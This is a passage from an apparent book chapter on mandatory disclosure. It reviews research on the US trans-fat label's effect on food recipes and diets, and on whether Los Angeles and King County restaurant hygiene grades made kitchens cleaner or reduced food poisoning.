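Shoppers also could not tell from the label whether an amount such as 1.5 g of trans fat was a lot. For saturated fat, the label shows a percentage of a recommended daily amount. Scientists had set no such amount for trans fat and advised people to eat as little as possible. FDA considered printing that advice as a footnote but dropped the idea.

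### What the regulator expected

Before the label existed, FDA estimated that American adults ate about 5.8 grams of trans fat a day, and its forecast implied that the label would reduce this by less than a tenth of a gram. FDA expected manufacturers to reformulate 30 of roughly 300 margarines, at a cost of $440,000 each, and shoppers to avoid a little more trans fat by choosing different products. Measured as a share of all calories eaten, the new recipes would lower trans fat intake by 0.0359 percentage points and shoppers' choices would lower it by 0.0019, so FDA attributed 95 percent of the expected reduction to producers.

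FDA deliberately kept these figures low. Its evidence suggested that shoppers might cut their trans fat by 0.5 to 5.5 percent, but the agency used 0.1 percent. It counted no reduction for foods other than margarine, although it thought that some crackers, cookies and doughnuts would eventually change. *Changes in fat contents of US snack foods* (Van Camp, Hooker and Lin, 2012) makes this cautious assumption sound like a prediction by saying that FDA did not anticipate a significant reduction in these other foods.

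In its 1999 proposal, FDA expected producers to remove trans fat from every margarine that still contained it, and its lowest forecast of the drop in trans fat was eleven times the one in the final rule. Commenters, some from the baking and shortening industries, replied that reformulation was slow and expensive, and the agency lowered its estimates.

Even the low forecast was enough to justify the rule. FDA put the total cost of testing, relabelling and reformulation at $139 million to $275 million. According to Van Camp and colleagues, the agency expected the label to prevent 240 to 480 deaths a year, assuming Americans would eat about 2 percent less industrial trans fat.

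### What happened to the recipes

Frito-Lay announced in 2002 that it was removing trans fat from Doritos, Tostitos and Cheetos. Nabisco reformulated some of its crackers and labelled them free of trans fat before the 2006 labelling deadline, according to *Friend or PHO*, an analysis of cracker prices. Food Safety News' *Dramatic Drop in U.S. Trans Fat Levels* (2012) attributes the early changes to the prospect of FDA action and to publicity about heart disease.

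A 2010 study by Mozaffarian, Jacobson and Greenstein found that trans fat had fallen by an average of 92 percent in 83 brand-name foods, all of which their makers had reformulated. The figure shows how much firms cut trans fat when they reformulated, but not how many firms did so. If 20 of 100 similar products lose 92 percent of their trans fat and the other 80 stay the same, the average reduction across all 100 is only about 18 percent.

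Two of the same researchers helped fill this gap with *Trends in Trans Fatty Acids Reformulations of US Supermarket and Brand-Name Foods* (Otite, Jacobson and colleagues, 2013), which tracked products that contained trans fat at the start, regardless of what happened to them later. In 2007, CSPI staff searched large supermarkets and found 360 major brand-name products with at least 0.5 grams per serving. The researchers checked the labels again in 2008, 2010 and 2011. Of the 270 products still on sale in 2011, 66 percent contained less trans fat than in 2007. The average for all 270 had fallen by 49 percent, from 1.9 to 0.9 grams per serving.

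The decline in average trans fat content slowed from 30 percent in the first year to 12 percent over the next two and 3 percent in the last. Reductions also varied widely among products and companies under the same rule. All 18 potato products, including French fries, had 0.5 grams or less by 2008, while popcorn still averaged 3.8 grams in 2011. Cole's Quality Foods removed trans fat from all four of its products on the list. American Pies, which also had four, cut its average by 3 percent and still used more than 4 grams per serving.

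The 49 percent figure probably understates the total change, because the list begins a year after the label became compulsory and leaves out products that firms had already reformulated. It also weights all products equally, regardless of sales. CSPI, which collected the data and employed two of the researchers, had campaigned for the label, but anyone could have checked the packets in a supermarket.

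Van Camp and colleagues instead studied new products, using a market-research database of more than 5,000 chips and cookies launched between 2001 and 2009. The share containing partially hydrogenated oil fell by 45 percentage points among new chips and 42 among new cookies. FDA had left both foods out of its forecast.

Chip makers switched mainly to sunflower and other oils low in saturated fat, and the saturated fat in chips showed no lasting change. Cookies were harder to reformulate because bakers want a fat that is fairly solid at room temperature. Many turned to palm oil, and its use in new cookies rose by 41 percentage points. The average cookie gained about half a gram of saturated fat per 30-gram serving, though the margin of error ran from almost zero to one gram. Van Camp and colleagues still expect these cookies to be better for the heart than the old ones, since trans fat is worse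 than saturated fat.

In *New Food Choices Free of Trans Fats*, US Department of Agriculture economists Rahkovsky, Martinez and Kuchler (2012) used the same database to measure the trans fat in new products. They found that the average new bakery product had 0.13 grams per serving in 2010, down from at least 0.49 grams in 2005, a fall of at least 73 percent. The true figure for 2005 was higher, because labelling was still voluntary and the economists counted products without a trans-fat figure as zero.

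### What happened in people's blood

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) measured trans fats in blood samples from 229 white adults in 2000 and 292 in 2009, and found that levels had fallen by 58 percent. *Blood Levels of Trans Fats Among American Adults Fell from 1999 to 2010* (Restrepo, 2017) covered adults of all ethnic groups and found a fall of 52.5 percent between 1999–2000 and 2009–2010, after adjusting for changes in the population and its habits. *Intake of trans-fats among US youth declined from 1999–2000 to 2009–2010* (Restrepo, 2020) found a fall of 61.9 percent among children and adolescents. *Plasma trans fatty acid concentrations in fasting adults declined* also found a decline, using samples from 1,613 people in the earlier period and 2,462 in the later one, so the small size of the CDC's first sample doesn't explain the result.

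Americans were clearly eating much less trans fat, but neither the 58 percent nor the 52.5 percent isolates the effect of the label. Both compare two dates, without a comparison group of Americans who lived without the label. Both also start about three years before FDA issued the rule, so they include any changes that companies made for other reasons in those years. A blood test cannot distinguish trans fat in a packet of crackers from trans fat in a restaurant meal. It also cannot show whether someone ate less because a recipe changed or because they bought something else.

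Restrepo's separate results for two kinds of trans fat are another reason for caution. Among adults, the kind common in partially hydrogenated oil fell by 58.6 percent, but the kind common in dairy products also fell by 51.3 percent, although producers weren't removing trans fat from milk. The second decline resembles a failed placebo test, though an imperfect one, because partially hydrogenated oil also contains some of the dairy kind, so reformulation would reduce both. But a broader change in what people ate may have contributed too.

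### Bans, lawsuits, news and new oils

Food companies came under several other pressures at about the same time as the label. Twelve cities and counties, along with California and Puerto Rico, banned trans fat in restaurants. These bans covered 20 percent of the US population, according to NPR's *The Skinny On Trans Fats*. Downs and colleagues suggest that the bans help explain why blood levels of trans fat fell so far.

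The bans can directly explain only part of the decline in trans fat. They covered 20 percent of the population. If those people had been eating as much trans fat as everyone else, removing all of it from their diets would have lowered the national average by 20 percent, well short of the 50 to 60 percent drop in the blood studies. The direct effect would have been smaller still because the bans applied only to restaurant food. Their indirect effect could have been larger if national chains changed their frying oil everywhere.

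News coverage of trans fat grew sharply. Rahkovsky and colleagues counted 3,123 stories in 109 American newspapers in 2006 and 3,703 in 2007. Much of the coverage was about New York City's ban, which the city's health board approved in December 2006. Of the 15 reports on evening television news in 2006, five discussed CSPI's lawsuit demanding that KFC change its frying oil, and only two discussed the new label. If publicity made companies change their recipes, little of it was about the label.

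New oils were also reaching the market. FDA noted in 2003 that suppliers were developing stable frying oils with little trans fat, and suggested that restaurants might adopt them once packaged-food companies had created demand. But a company has no reason to pay more for a new oil unless customers, regulators or courts might object to the old one.

Two pieces of evidence favour the label over these other explanations. The first is timing. Van Camp and colleagues found that the use of partially hydrogenated oil in chips fell most in 2003, when FDA issued the rule, in 2006, when it took effect, and in 2008, when manufacturers' last extensions ran out. In cookies it fell most in 2006 and 2009, which matches the rule's timetable less closely, although cookies were harder to reformulate.

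The second comes from restaurants, which had no label. In 2005 New York City asked its restaurants to stop using trans fat. According to Downs and colleagues, the number that fried with partially hydrogenated oil did not fall, and the city then imposed its ban. Makers of packaged food were reformulating during the same period, amid much the same science and press coverage. The comparison is rough, because a small restaurant has fewer resources than Frito-Lay and there was far less coverage in 2005 than in 2007. But it suggests that publicity and a request were not enough where customers couldn't see how much trans fat was in their food.

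### What shoppers did

In a Los Angeles supermarket chain, news coverage of trans fat affected sales of two out of seven products containing it in the year before the label became compulsory, and six out of seven afterwards. The label seems to have helped shoppers act on what they had just heard or read, but the effects were strongest within about a week of the coverage and then faded.

Many shoppers also seem to have missed the trans-fat information on the packet. In another supermarket experiment, a "no trans fat" shelf label raised sales, even though many of the products already carried the same claim on the front and all had to show the amount of trans fat on the back.

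Rahkovsky and colleagues counted a new product as successful if it reached at least 1 percent of the stores in a large sample. New bakery products had the same success rate, 24 percent, with or without trans fat. But among those without it, 32 percent of the products that advertised its absence succeeded, compared with 22 percent of those that did not. The gap was wider for baby food, at 61 and 37 percent, although no new baby food contained trans fat. So a claim on the front of the packet was associated with success even when competing new products had no trans fat either.

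This comparison is only suggestive, because large companies may be better both at marketing and at getting many stores to stock their products. But a food company looking at similar sales figures would have had good reason to want the claim.

*A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2019) is the broadest comparison of how labels affect producers and consumers. It pooled 60 studies from 11 countries on all kinds of food labels, including calorie counts on menus.

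| Response to labelling | Average change | 95% confidence interval | Number of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry: trans fat in products | −64.3% | −91.1% to −37.5% | 3 |
| Industry: sodium in products | −8.9% | −17.3% to −0.6% | 4 |
| Consumers: calories | −6.6% | −8.8% to −4.4% | 31 |
| Consumers: total fat | −10.6% | −17.7% to −3.5% | 13 |
| Consumers: vegetables | +13.5% | +2.4% to +24.6% | 5 |

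The 64 percent figure for producers rests on three results about a single ingredient, while the 7 percent figure for consumers describes calories, which people find much harder to give up, so the table doesn't show that producers respond nine times as strongly as consumers. For sodium, the industry's response was about as large as the consumer responses. Tufts University's *Front and center* (2018), the press release for the study, adds that labels had no significant effect on the calories, saturated fat or fibre in products, although few studies had measured this. It also acknowledges that many of the 60 studies were not randomised. Large producer responses to food labels may therefore be unusual, and may be well known mainly because of trans fat.

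Unlike the research on British salt, none of these studies divides the fall in trans fat between recipes and shopping. FDA's forecasts allow a rough guess. Its highest estimate was that shoppers' direct choices would lower their intake by 5.5 percent. If that was right, and adults' intake fell by about as much as Restrepo's 52.5 percent, shoppers' direct choices account for roughly a tenth of the fall. The estimate came from research on other nutrients and could be far off, but it would have to be several times too low for shoppers to have mattered as much as recipes.

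### Why producers moved

A company that wanted to remove trans fat knew what to take out, because nearly all of it came from one ingredient the company had added, partially hydrogenated oil. Dariush Mozaffarian, the senior researcher on the meta-analysis, points out in the Tufts release that trans fat and sodium, the two things industry reduced, are both additives. Calories and natural fat are part of the food, so a cheese maker can't remove them without changing the cheese.

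Large firms, at least, could also afford the substitutes. Reformulating a margarine cost $440,000, a modest expense for a product sold in every supermarket. The FDA found that margarines already reformulated to remove trans fat cost shoppers no more than the others. But Downs and colleagues cite two studies in which margarines with less trans fat cost more, and Rahkovsky and colleagues note that the first companies to switch pushed up the price of some replacement oils.

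The label also gave companies a number they could advertise. The FDA had declined to define an official "trans fat free" claim, but it allowed manufacturers to print "0 g trans fat" on the front of the package as a statement of fact. Such claims were rare before 2004. By 2009 they appeared on almost 11 percent of new food and drink products, a larger share than advertised low or reduced fat.

The rounding rule made zero easier to reach, because labels show zero for anything below 0.5 grams of trans fat. In the survey by Otite and colleagues, 178 products cut their trans fat, and 146 of them ended up below that line. Half of those 146 still contained partially hydrogenated oil. The products that stayed above the line averaged 1.9 grams in 2011, the same as in 2007. Going from 3 grams to 2 would have cost money and given the company nothing to advertise, so firms mostly cut enough for the label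 to show zero or left the recipe alone.

Rounding misled people who ate several servings of a "0 g" food, but it probably also led some companies to remove most of the fat when they could not have removed all of it. Not every company stopped at the threshold. Van Camp and colleagues found that the share of new chips that reported zero but still contained the oil kept falling after 2006.

The companies' calculation depended on shoppers recognising trans fat as a danger. In a 2001–02 US survey, 46 percent of people said it was unhealthy, and the figure probably rose as coverage increased. Brazil also required trans-fat labels, but Downs and colleagues report that some Brazilian margarines had trans-fat levels above 50 percent even after that. They suggest that few Brazilians knew what trans fat was.

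### Where the label stopped

Downs and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of trans-fat policies, including voluntary agreements, labels and bans, in seven countries. Every kind of policy was associated with less trans fat in food, but much more remained under some kinds than others.

| Policy | Food | Share free of trans fat |
|---|---|---|
| National ban | All food | Close to 100% |
| Local ban | Fried restaurant food | 95–99.5% |
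| Compulsory label | Supermarket food | 95% |
| Compulsory label | Margarines and spreads | 67–79% |
| Compulsory label | Bakery products | 42–77% |
| Voluntary limits | Restaurant frying oil | 45% |

The comparison makes the American policies look better than they were, because American studies counted anything below 0.5 grams per serving as free of trans fat, while other countries used 0.2 grams. Most of the studies only compared food before and after a policy, and four of the nine studies of bans didn't describe their methods in detail. Local bans also had gaps, and people in New York could still buy a fast-food meal with 5 grams of trans fat. But national bans such as Denmark's, unlike any of the labels, nearly eliminated industrial trans fat.

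Labels fail to protect some groups more than others. In Canada, which combined labels with voluntary limits, some companies launched margarines with little trans fat but kept selling the old kind at a lower price, so the poorest shoppers were the most likely to buy it. Average trans-fat intake fell by 30 percent, but teenage boys still ate twice the recommended maximum.

In the United States, the FDA took the first step towards a ban in 2013. It said trans fat remained a major health concern even though people were eating less of it, according to a Chicago Tribune report quoted by the legal blog Overlawyered. In 2015 the agency ruled that partially hydrogenated oil was no longer "generally recognized as safe" and gave manufacturers three years to remove it from most foods. The label had probably made this easier, since many large companies had already shown they could do without the oil.

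FDA's acting commissioner, Stephen Ostroff, said the ban would "prevent thousands of fatal heart attacks every year", according to ConsumerAffairs' *Trans Fat and Food Label Concerns*. FDA had forecast that the label would prevent 240 to 480 deaths a year, but that estimate was deliberately low, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, nine years after the label became compulsory, and after blood levels of trans fat had fallen by more than half, FDA expected to save thousands of lives a year by removing the trans fat that remained. Much of it was in restaurant meals, in foods whose makers had never changed the recipe, and in products already labeled "0 g".

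## Did restaurant hygiene grades make kitchens cleaner?

The trans-fat label did not apply to most restaurants, but restaurants in Los Angeles County were already subject to a hygiene disclosure law. On three evenings in November 1997, a local CBS station showed hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens under the title "Behind the Kitchen Door". A month later the county's Board of Supervisors voted unanimously to require grade cards, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998.

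The county had inspected and scored restaurants for many years without requiring them to show customers the results. Now a score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. A restaurant that scored below 70 got a card with the score itself. Inspectors issued cards across almost the whole county, but each of its 88 cities decided whether restaurants had to display them. Most cities required this within a year, and until then owners could choose.

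The rule is well suited to research because it came suddenly and reached restaurants at different times. Each restaurant received its first grade card only at its next inspection, and inspectors timed their visits at random.

### Scores and sales

*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) combined records of every hygiene inspection in the county from 1996 to 1998, the quarterly sales of 13,544 restaurants from confidential tax data, and hospital admissions throughout California from 1995 to 1999.

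Average inspection scores rose from about 75 to about 90 over the three years, but much of the rise came from changes in the scoring. Until July 1997, inspectors could deduct up to 40 points for their overall impression of a restaurant. Dropping that item raised scores by about 8 points, and another revision in March 1998 raised them by about 2 more. After allowing for both, Jin and Leslie estimate that compulsory display raised scores by 4.4 points, or 5.3 percent.

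A weakness of this estimate is that it relies mainly on comparing scores before and after the rule took effect. Every restaurant got a card at its first inspection under the rule, so there was no group inspected without cards over the same period. The second scoring change also came only two months after the first cards, which leaves little time to separate its effect from that of the cards.

The sales figures allow a better comparison, because restaurants still waiting for an inspection show how sales were changing without cards. Before the cards, a restaurant's sales did not respond to changes in its hygiene score. Once restaurants had to display the cards, sales rose by 5.7 percent at those with an A and by 0.7 percent at those with a B, and fell by about 1 percent at those with a C. The average restaurant had sales of about $260,000 a year, so an A was worth roughly $13,000 a year more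 than a B.

Diners therefore did respond to the grades, and more clearly than the public did to the toxics inventory or the trans-fat label. Owners who cleaned their kitchens had customers to win or lose, so the case cannot show that disclosure changes producers even when consumers ignore it.

Where display was voluntary, restaurants with an A gained 3.3 percent, and those with lower grades did not do significantly worse. Jin and Leslie suggest that diners misunderstood the rule. News reports had emphasised that display was compulsory, so a diner who saw no card may have assumed that the inspector had not yet visited. If so, an owner could hide a B without losing business. The unravelling argument fails here because it depends on customers thinking worse of a restaurant that doesn't display its grade.

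Scores nevertheless rose by 3.25 points where display was voluntary, almost as much as where it was mandatory. Jin and Leslie warn against drawing a strong conclusion about whether compulsion adds much to a standard card, because owners in the voluntary cities could see that compulsion was probably coming and may have prepared for it.

Restaurants also had reasons to keep clean before anyone posted a grade. In *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene*, Jin and Leslie found that chain restaurants had an incentive to protect the chain's name, although franchised branches tended to rely on the efforts of the others. The incentive also varied with how many customers were likely to return. Grade cards still brought a significant improvement in hygiene beyond what these incentives had achieved.

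### Cleaner kitchens or kinder inspectors?

A higher score can mean a cleaner kitchen or a more generous inspector. Before the grade cards, scores were spread smoothly. Afterwards, many restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest score that earns an A. Some owners may have aimed for 90 and stopped there, but Jin and Leslie think it is much more likely that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short of an A.

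To find out whether kitchens had also improved, they looked at building faults such as poor ventilation, bad lighting, damaged walls and too few lavatories. An inspector can easily ignore one cook who forgets to wash his hands, but ignoring a missing ventilator is riskier because the next inspector may ask how long it has been missing. Owners also can't fix a wall just for the hour of the inspection. Points deducted for these faults fell by 19 percent after the cards arrived.

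The hospital records seemed to be stronger evidence. In 1998, Los Angeles admissions for digestive illnesses usually caused by food fell by 13.3 percent. Admissions for the same illnesses rose by 3.2 percent in the rest of California, and Los Angeles admissions for other digestive disorders rose by 2.9 percent. With more detailed adjustments, Jin and Leslie estimated that compulsory cards had reduced foodborne admissions by 20 percent.

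Admissions could fall without any kitchen becoming cleaner, if diners simply moved from dirty restaurants to clean ones. To separate the two explanations, they started from an equation for the number of people admitted in each area:

admissions = population × [x × p(restaurant) + (1 − x) × p(home)]

Here x is the share of meals that people eat in restaurants, and each p is the chance that eating there puts someone in hospital. The restaurant risk is an average over cleaner and dirtier restaurants, weighted by their share of sales. The sales data therefore show how much this risk should have fallen just because customers switched to cleaner restaurants, and any further fall must have another cause.

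Jin and Leslie ranked restaurants by their relative scores, so that inspectors marking every restaurant more generously would not affect the result. They found that hospital admissions had fallen by more than customers switching restaurants could explain. Meals at home and in restaurants had become safer by similar amounts. Supermarkets also received grade cards, so they concluded that both supermarkets and restaurants had become cleaner.

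The method can rule out customers switching restaurants as the whole explanation, but it can't identify what else made food safer. Jin and Leslie attributed the rest of the improvement to the grade cards because they knew of nothing else that had reduced food poisoning in Los Angeles then.

### The outbreak before the cards

The 20 percent figure became one of the most influential results in research on disclosure. Fung and colleagues relied entirely on evidence from Los Angeles when they rated restaurant grades as highly effective. Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York to the United Kingdom and South Korea, adopted grades after 2003. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61 percent of the adoption debates it identified.

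Ho and colleagues had also accepted the result and used it to plan a trial of grades in Seattle. They then found that hospital admissions for food poisoning varied so much from year to year that even a 20 percent effect would be hard to detect. To learn why the effect had been so clear in Los Angeles, they went back to the same state records and obtained admissions from 1983 to 2009, with one year missing. They also collected reports of foodborne illness from 1990 to 2015, which doctors and laboratories must file by law, and salmonella reports going back to 1964.

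The illness reports are more reliable for this purpose because they cover far more cases. From 1995 to 1999, Los Angeles averaged 1,701 laboratory-confirmed salmonella illnesses a year, but only 213 hospital admissions for salmonella.

The longer records show one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history. It hit Southern California in the years before the grade cards and peaked around 1994, while northern counties had no overall increase. The main source appears to have been contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. Five southern counties jointly warned the public about raw eggs, and egg producers began testing for salmonella and vaccinating their hens.

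Illness in Los Angeles had already been falling for several years before the first grade card appeared. Jin and Leslie could not see this because their hospital data began in 1995, just after the peak. Comparing Los Angeles with the rest of California added to the problem, because much of the rest of the state had no outbreak to recover from.

Neighbouring Orange County did not grade restaurants, and its salmonella rate in 1997 was nearly the same as that of Los Angeles, at about 20 cases per 100,000 people. In 1998 the rate fell by 20 percent in Los Angeles but by 41 percent in Orange County.

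The outbreak is also a simpler explanation for why home cooking and restaurant meals seemed to become safer at the same time. Fewer contaminated eggs would reduce the risk in both places, even if kitchens were no cleaner.

Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test. They applied the original method to the other southern counties as though these had introduced grade cards in 1998, although none had changed its policy. The imaginary compulsory and voluntary cards appeared to reduce hospital admissions for foodborne illness by about 24 and 27 percent. The original estimate therefore fails the test, since the same method and data gave 27 and 24 percent for the real cards in Los Angeles.

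### The missing term

The original analysis also had a statistical fault. It compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and foodborne illness with other digestive disorders that clean kitchens should not affect, such as ulcers and appendicitis. Using both comparisons together is called a triple difference.

Let F be the average logarithm of foodborne admissions and D the same for other digestive admissions. Small changes in a logarithm are close to percentage changes, so a fall of 0.20 means a fall of about 18 percent. The effect of grades is:

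effect = [(F after − F before in LA) − (F after − F before elsewhere)] − [(D after − D before in LA) − (D after − D before elsewhere)]

The first bracket is an ordinary difference-in-differences for foodborne illness, and the second is the same calculation for the other disorders. Subtracting the second removes anything that changed hospital admissions in Los Angeles in general, such as a hospital closing or a change in the population.

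Researchers usually calculate this with a regression. In simplified form, with compulsory and voluntary cards combined, the full version is:

ln(admissions) = fixed effects for place, illness and time + β₁(LA × after) + β₃(foodborne × after) + γ(LA × after × foodborne)

Each term in brackets equals 1 when all its conditions hold and 0 otherwise, and γ is the effect of the grades. Jin and Leslie left out the β₃ term, which lets foodborne illness follow its own trend outside Los Angeles. Their model therefore fit one trend to both kinds of illness in the comparison area, although foodborne admissions were falling there while other admissions were rising.

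Ho and colleagues show how much this matters when the rest of Southern California, which went through the same outbreak, is the comparison area.

| Change after January 1998 (logarithms) | Without the missing term | Full triple difference |
|---|---|---|
| Foodborne, Los Angeles | −0.20 | −0.19 |
| Foodborne, rest of Southern California | −0.05 | −0.19 |
| Other digestive, Los Angeles | +0.09 | +0.08 |
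| Other digestive, rest of Southern California | −0.05 | +0.09 |
| Estimated effect of grades | −0.28 | +0.02 |

Foodborne admissions really fell by 0.19 in the comparison area, and other digestive admissions rose by 0.09. The model without the missing term gives both a fall of 0.05, roughly the average of the two. Los Angeles then seems to have had an unusually large fall in foodborne illness and an unusual rise in everything else, and both errors make the grades look better. With the term included, the effect disappears. (The last row differs slightly from the sums above it because of rounding.)

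Adding the term does not by itself remove the effect in every version of the analysis. When Ho and colleagues kept all of California as the comparison and used the original list of illnesses, the estimate for compulsory cards shrank from −0.31 to −0.20 but remained statistically significant. When they added campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning missing from the original list, the estimate shrank further to −0.10 and was no longer significant. Including campylobacter reduces the weight of salmonella, and therefore the influence of the outbreak.

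They did not re-examine the results on inspection scores or restaurant sales, and say they have no evidence against them. Their criticism applies only to the results on illness, including those in a later paper that Jin and Leslie wrote with public-health researchers in 2005. CityHealth's *A, B, or C?*, a page that encourages local governments to adopt grades, still cites that paper's smaller estimate of a 13.1 percent fall in hospital admissions in Los Angeles.

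### Could the grades have protected the whole region?

Jin and Leslie (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading: Reply*, maintain that hospital admissions for foodborne illness in Los Angeles fell relative to the rest of the state. They acknowledge that the fall is clear only when compared with central and northern California, and is insignificant when compared with the rest of the south. They suggest that the grades may also have affected neighbouring counties. If restaurants in Orange County also became cleaner because of the Los Angeles rule, comparing the two counties would hide a real benefit.

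Spillovers on this scale are hard to believe. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, point out that Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, and that San Diego is about as far from Los Angeles as Hartford is from New York. Few people in San Diego would have chosen between restaurants in the two cities.

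The timing doesn't fit a spillover from Los Angeles either. The city had more than 20,000 restaurants, and inspectors visited each of them once or twice a year, so it took months to hand out the cards. Any benefit should have grown gradually and appeared in Los Angeles before it spread, but the original method yields an effect of the same size across the whole south within the first three months of 1998. Restaurant chains are also a poor explanation for the spillover, because a chain that raised its standards everywhere would have done so in San Francisco too, and the spillover is supposed to be absent in the north.

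Handan-Nader and Ho also extended the reply's tests back by two years, to 1993. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness in Los Angeles and northern California had not moved in parallel before the grade cards, which makes northern California a poor comparison. Cleaner kitchens should also have reduced illness from other germs, but the illness reports show a disproportionate fall in Los Angeles around 1998 only for salmonella.

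The two sides now agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. According to Handan-Nader and Ho, the reply accepts that results with the missing term are more trustworthy, and that foodborne admissions followed similar paths in Los Angeles and the rest of the south. It also accepts that media attention, political pressure and educational efforts could have affected the results. The two sides still disagree about why the whole region improved. The outbreak explains this much better than the grades do, because the improvement began about four years before the grades were introduced.

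### What happens to the inspectors

The US Public Health Service proposed letter grades for restaurants in 1940, drawing on a system for grading milk, and by one estimate about 400 American cities were using them by 1951. Federal officials later lost confidence in grades because they worried that diners would misunderstand the results and that a kitchen could be filthy a week after earning an A. The federal model code dropped grades in 1976 and numerical scores by 1993.

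*Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, five of which graded restaurants. It focused on San Diego and New York, where the grades had failed in different ways.

San Diego has graded restaurants since 1947, and by the time of the study nearly every restaurant had an A. A grade that almost everyone receives doesn't help diners choose and gives owners little reason to improve. Scores in San Diego, as in Los Angeles, cluster just above the 90 needed for an A. One San Diego inspector said in 1980 that some colleagues would give a B for an 89, but that he usually gave a warning instead.

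New York began grading in July 2010, and its grades varied widely. But a restaurant's score in one year poorly predicted how clean it would be later. Ho attributes this partly to the city's complicated inspection criteria, which different inspectors applied differently. Supporters of simple disclosure had concentrated on making grades easy for diners to read, which does not make the underlying inspections reliable.

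The grades also led inspectors to spend less time on the most dangerous restaurants and more on settling the grades of low-risk ones, because owners care a great deal whether they get an A or a B. New York set aside $3.2 million for grading, which raised its food-safety budget by about 19 percent, although disclosure usually seems cheap because firms do most of the work.

Mayor Michael Bloomberg said New York's hygiene grades had made restaurants cleaner and safer. Ho found no discernible reduction in foodborne illness, but he published little more than two years after the grades began, and later evidence could differ. CityHealth reports improved sanitary conditions in New York, but if that means better inspection scores, changes in how inspectors scored restaurants could explain some of the improvement.

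Diners' reactions may not push every owner to improve, either. *Is Public Grading Worth the Costs?*, a 2015 draft study of New York, notes that some restaurants have captive customers who will hardly look at the grade. It also suggests that customers may sort themselves between restaurants in a way that weakens the incentive to improve. A restaurant that keeps enough customers with a B can avoid the cost of earning an A.

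### A randomised trial in Seattle

The best way to avoid the problems of the Los Angeles study is to introduce grades at random. When Seattle and the rest of King County adopted grades in 2017, Handan-Nader, Ho and Elias ran what they describe in *Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design* (2020) as the first randomised trial of restaurant grading and health.

The researchers couldn't randomly assign grading to individual restaurants, because health officials can seldom trace an illness to one kitchen. Of 3,280 complaints between 2011 and 2016, laboratory tests linked only 21 to a restaurant in the county. The county also insisted on grading every restaurant by the end of 2017. So the researchers divided much of the county into four regions and randomly chose the order in which the regions would get grades, one every three months. If grades prevent illness, it should fall first in the first region,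 then in the second, and so on. A county-wide outbreak would affect all four regions at once, so it would not be mistaken for an effect of the grades.

Existing districts had such different histories of illness that comparing them would have been unreliable, so the researchers used a computer search to group postcodes into regions where illness had followed similar trends. They calculated that the final design had an 85 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent fall in illness, and a 4 percent chance of finding an effect when there was none.

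King County had tried to avoid the weaknesses of older systems. It based each rating on a restaurant's last four inspections instead of one, counted only the more serious violations, and adjusted for how strict inspectors were in each area. Inspectors had also made joint visits, which had improved the consistency of their scoring in an earlier trial.

The ratings did not reduce illness. Reported cases rose by 0.15 per 10,000 people each quarter, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 0.07 to a rise of 0.44. The county normally had about one case per 10,000 people each quarter, so the best case in that range is a fall of roughly 7 percent. Hospital admissions did not change noticeably either.

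A separate team, independent of the county's inspectors and trained in part by the FDA, also spent 18 months observing how restaurants in the trial handled food. Its members gave no grades and issued no reports, so they had no reason to be lenient. They found no appreciable improvement after the ratings began. The county's inspectors may have become less willing to record serious violations for the same practices. Jin and Leslie suspected the same problem in Los Angeles, but in this trial the independent team's observations could help separate changes in inspectors' behaviour from changes in restaurants' behaviour.

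The ratings may have prompted more people to report suspected food poisoning. This could help officials find outbreaks sooner, but Handan-Nader and colleagues are unsure whether the effect would last.

The trial followed reported illness only until early 2018, so it could have missed improvements that took years. The reports include illness from food eaten at home, so if restaurants caused half of the cases, a 7 percent fall overall would mean a worthwhile 14 percent fall in illness from restaurants. Restaurants near a regional boundary might also have improved before their own ratings arrived. But Los Angeles was said to have achieved a 20 percent fall almost at once, and the trial found no sign of a similar effect.

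### Scores, demand and illness

Scores rose in Los Angeles after the cards, and nobody has overturned that finding. It is uncertain how much of the rise came from cleaner kitchens. Some of it came from inspectors who rounded 89 up to 90. The drop in building faults suggests that some owners did make repairs, but the county introduced a new certification programme at the same time as the cards, and the television report had embarrassed the whole trade. Kitchens in Los Angeles probably became somewhat cleaner, though by less than the scores suggest, and the cards account for only part of the improvement. In King County, where independent observers could check, kitchens did not measurably improve.

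The evidence on demand is better. In Los Angeles, an A brought a restaurant about 5 percent more in sales than a B. Before grading, sales there had not varied with hygiene. The result comes from one county in the first year of its grades, when people still remembered the television report. It would be risky to expect the same effect in a city like San Diego, where nearly every restaurant has an A.

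There is no credible evidence that grades reduced illness. The estimated reduction in Los Angeles does not hold up when the county is compared with its neighbours, and the King County trial found no benefit. Grades could still reduce illness by a few percent, because food poisoning is so hard to trace that neither study could detect an effect that small.

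## Why do firms change when few people read what they disclose?

Restaurant owners in Los Angeles had reason to care about their grades, because diners saw the cards and some ate elsewhere. Most disclosures have a much smaller audience. Since 2012 the EPA has published the greenhouse gas emissions of thousands of American industrial sites. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) reports that the agency's main database for advanced users drew just over 100,000 page views for these figures between 2013 and mid-2020, or roughly 40 a day. When the EPA first proposed the programme, it received 766 letters about the largest source of emissions. Most came from manufacturers who thought the rule demanded too much detail, while only seven came from environmental groups and none from investors. The sites still cut their emissions after the figures became public.

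Firms may change for several reasons, and each would produce a different pattern. If managers learn from measuring their own pollution, firms should improve before anyone else sees the figures. If managers learn from their rivals' figures, firms can't improve until those are published. If managers fear losing customers, the firms whose customers can most easily leave should react most. Many firms probably have more than one reason, but researchers can test for these differences.

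### Guessing how customers will react

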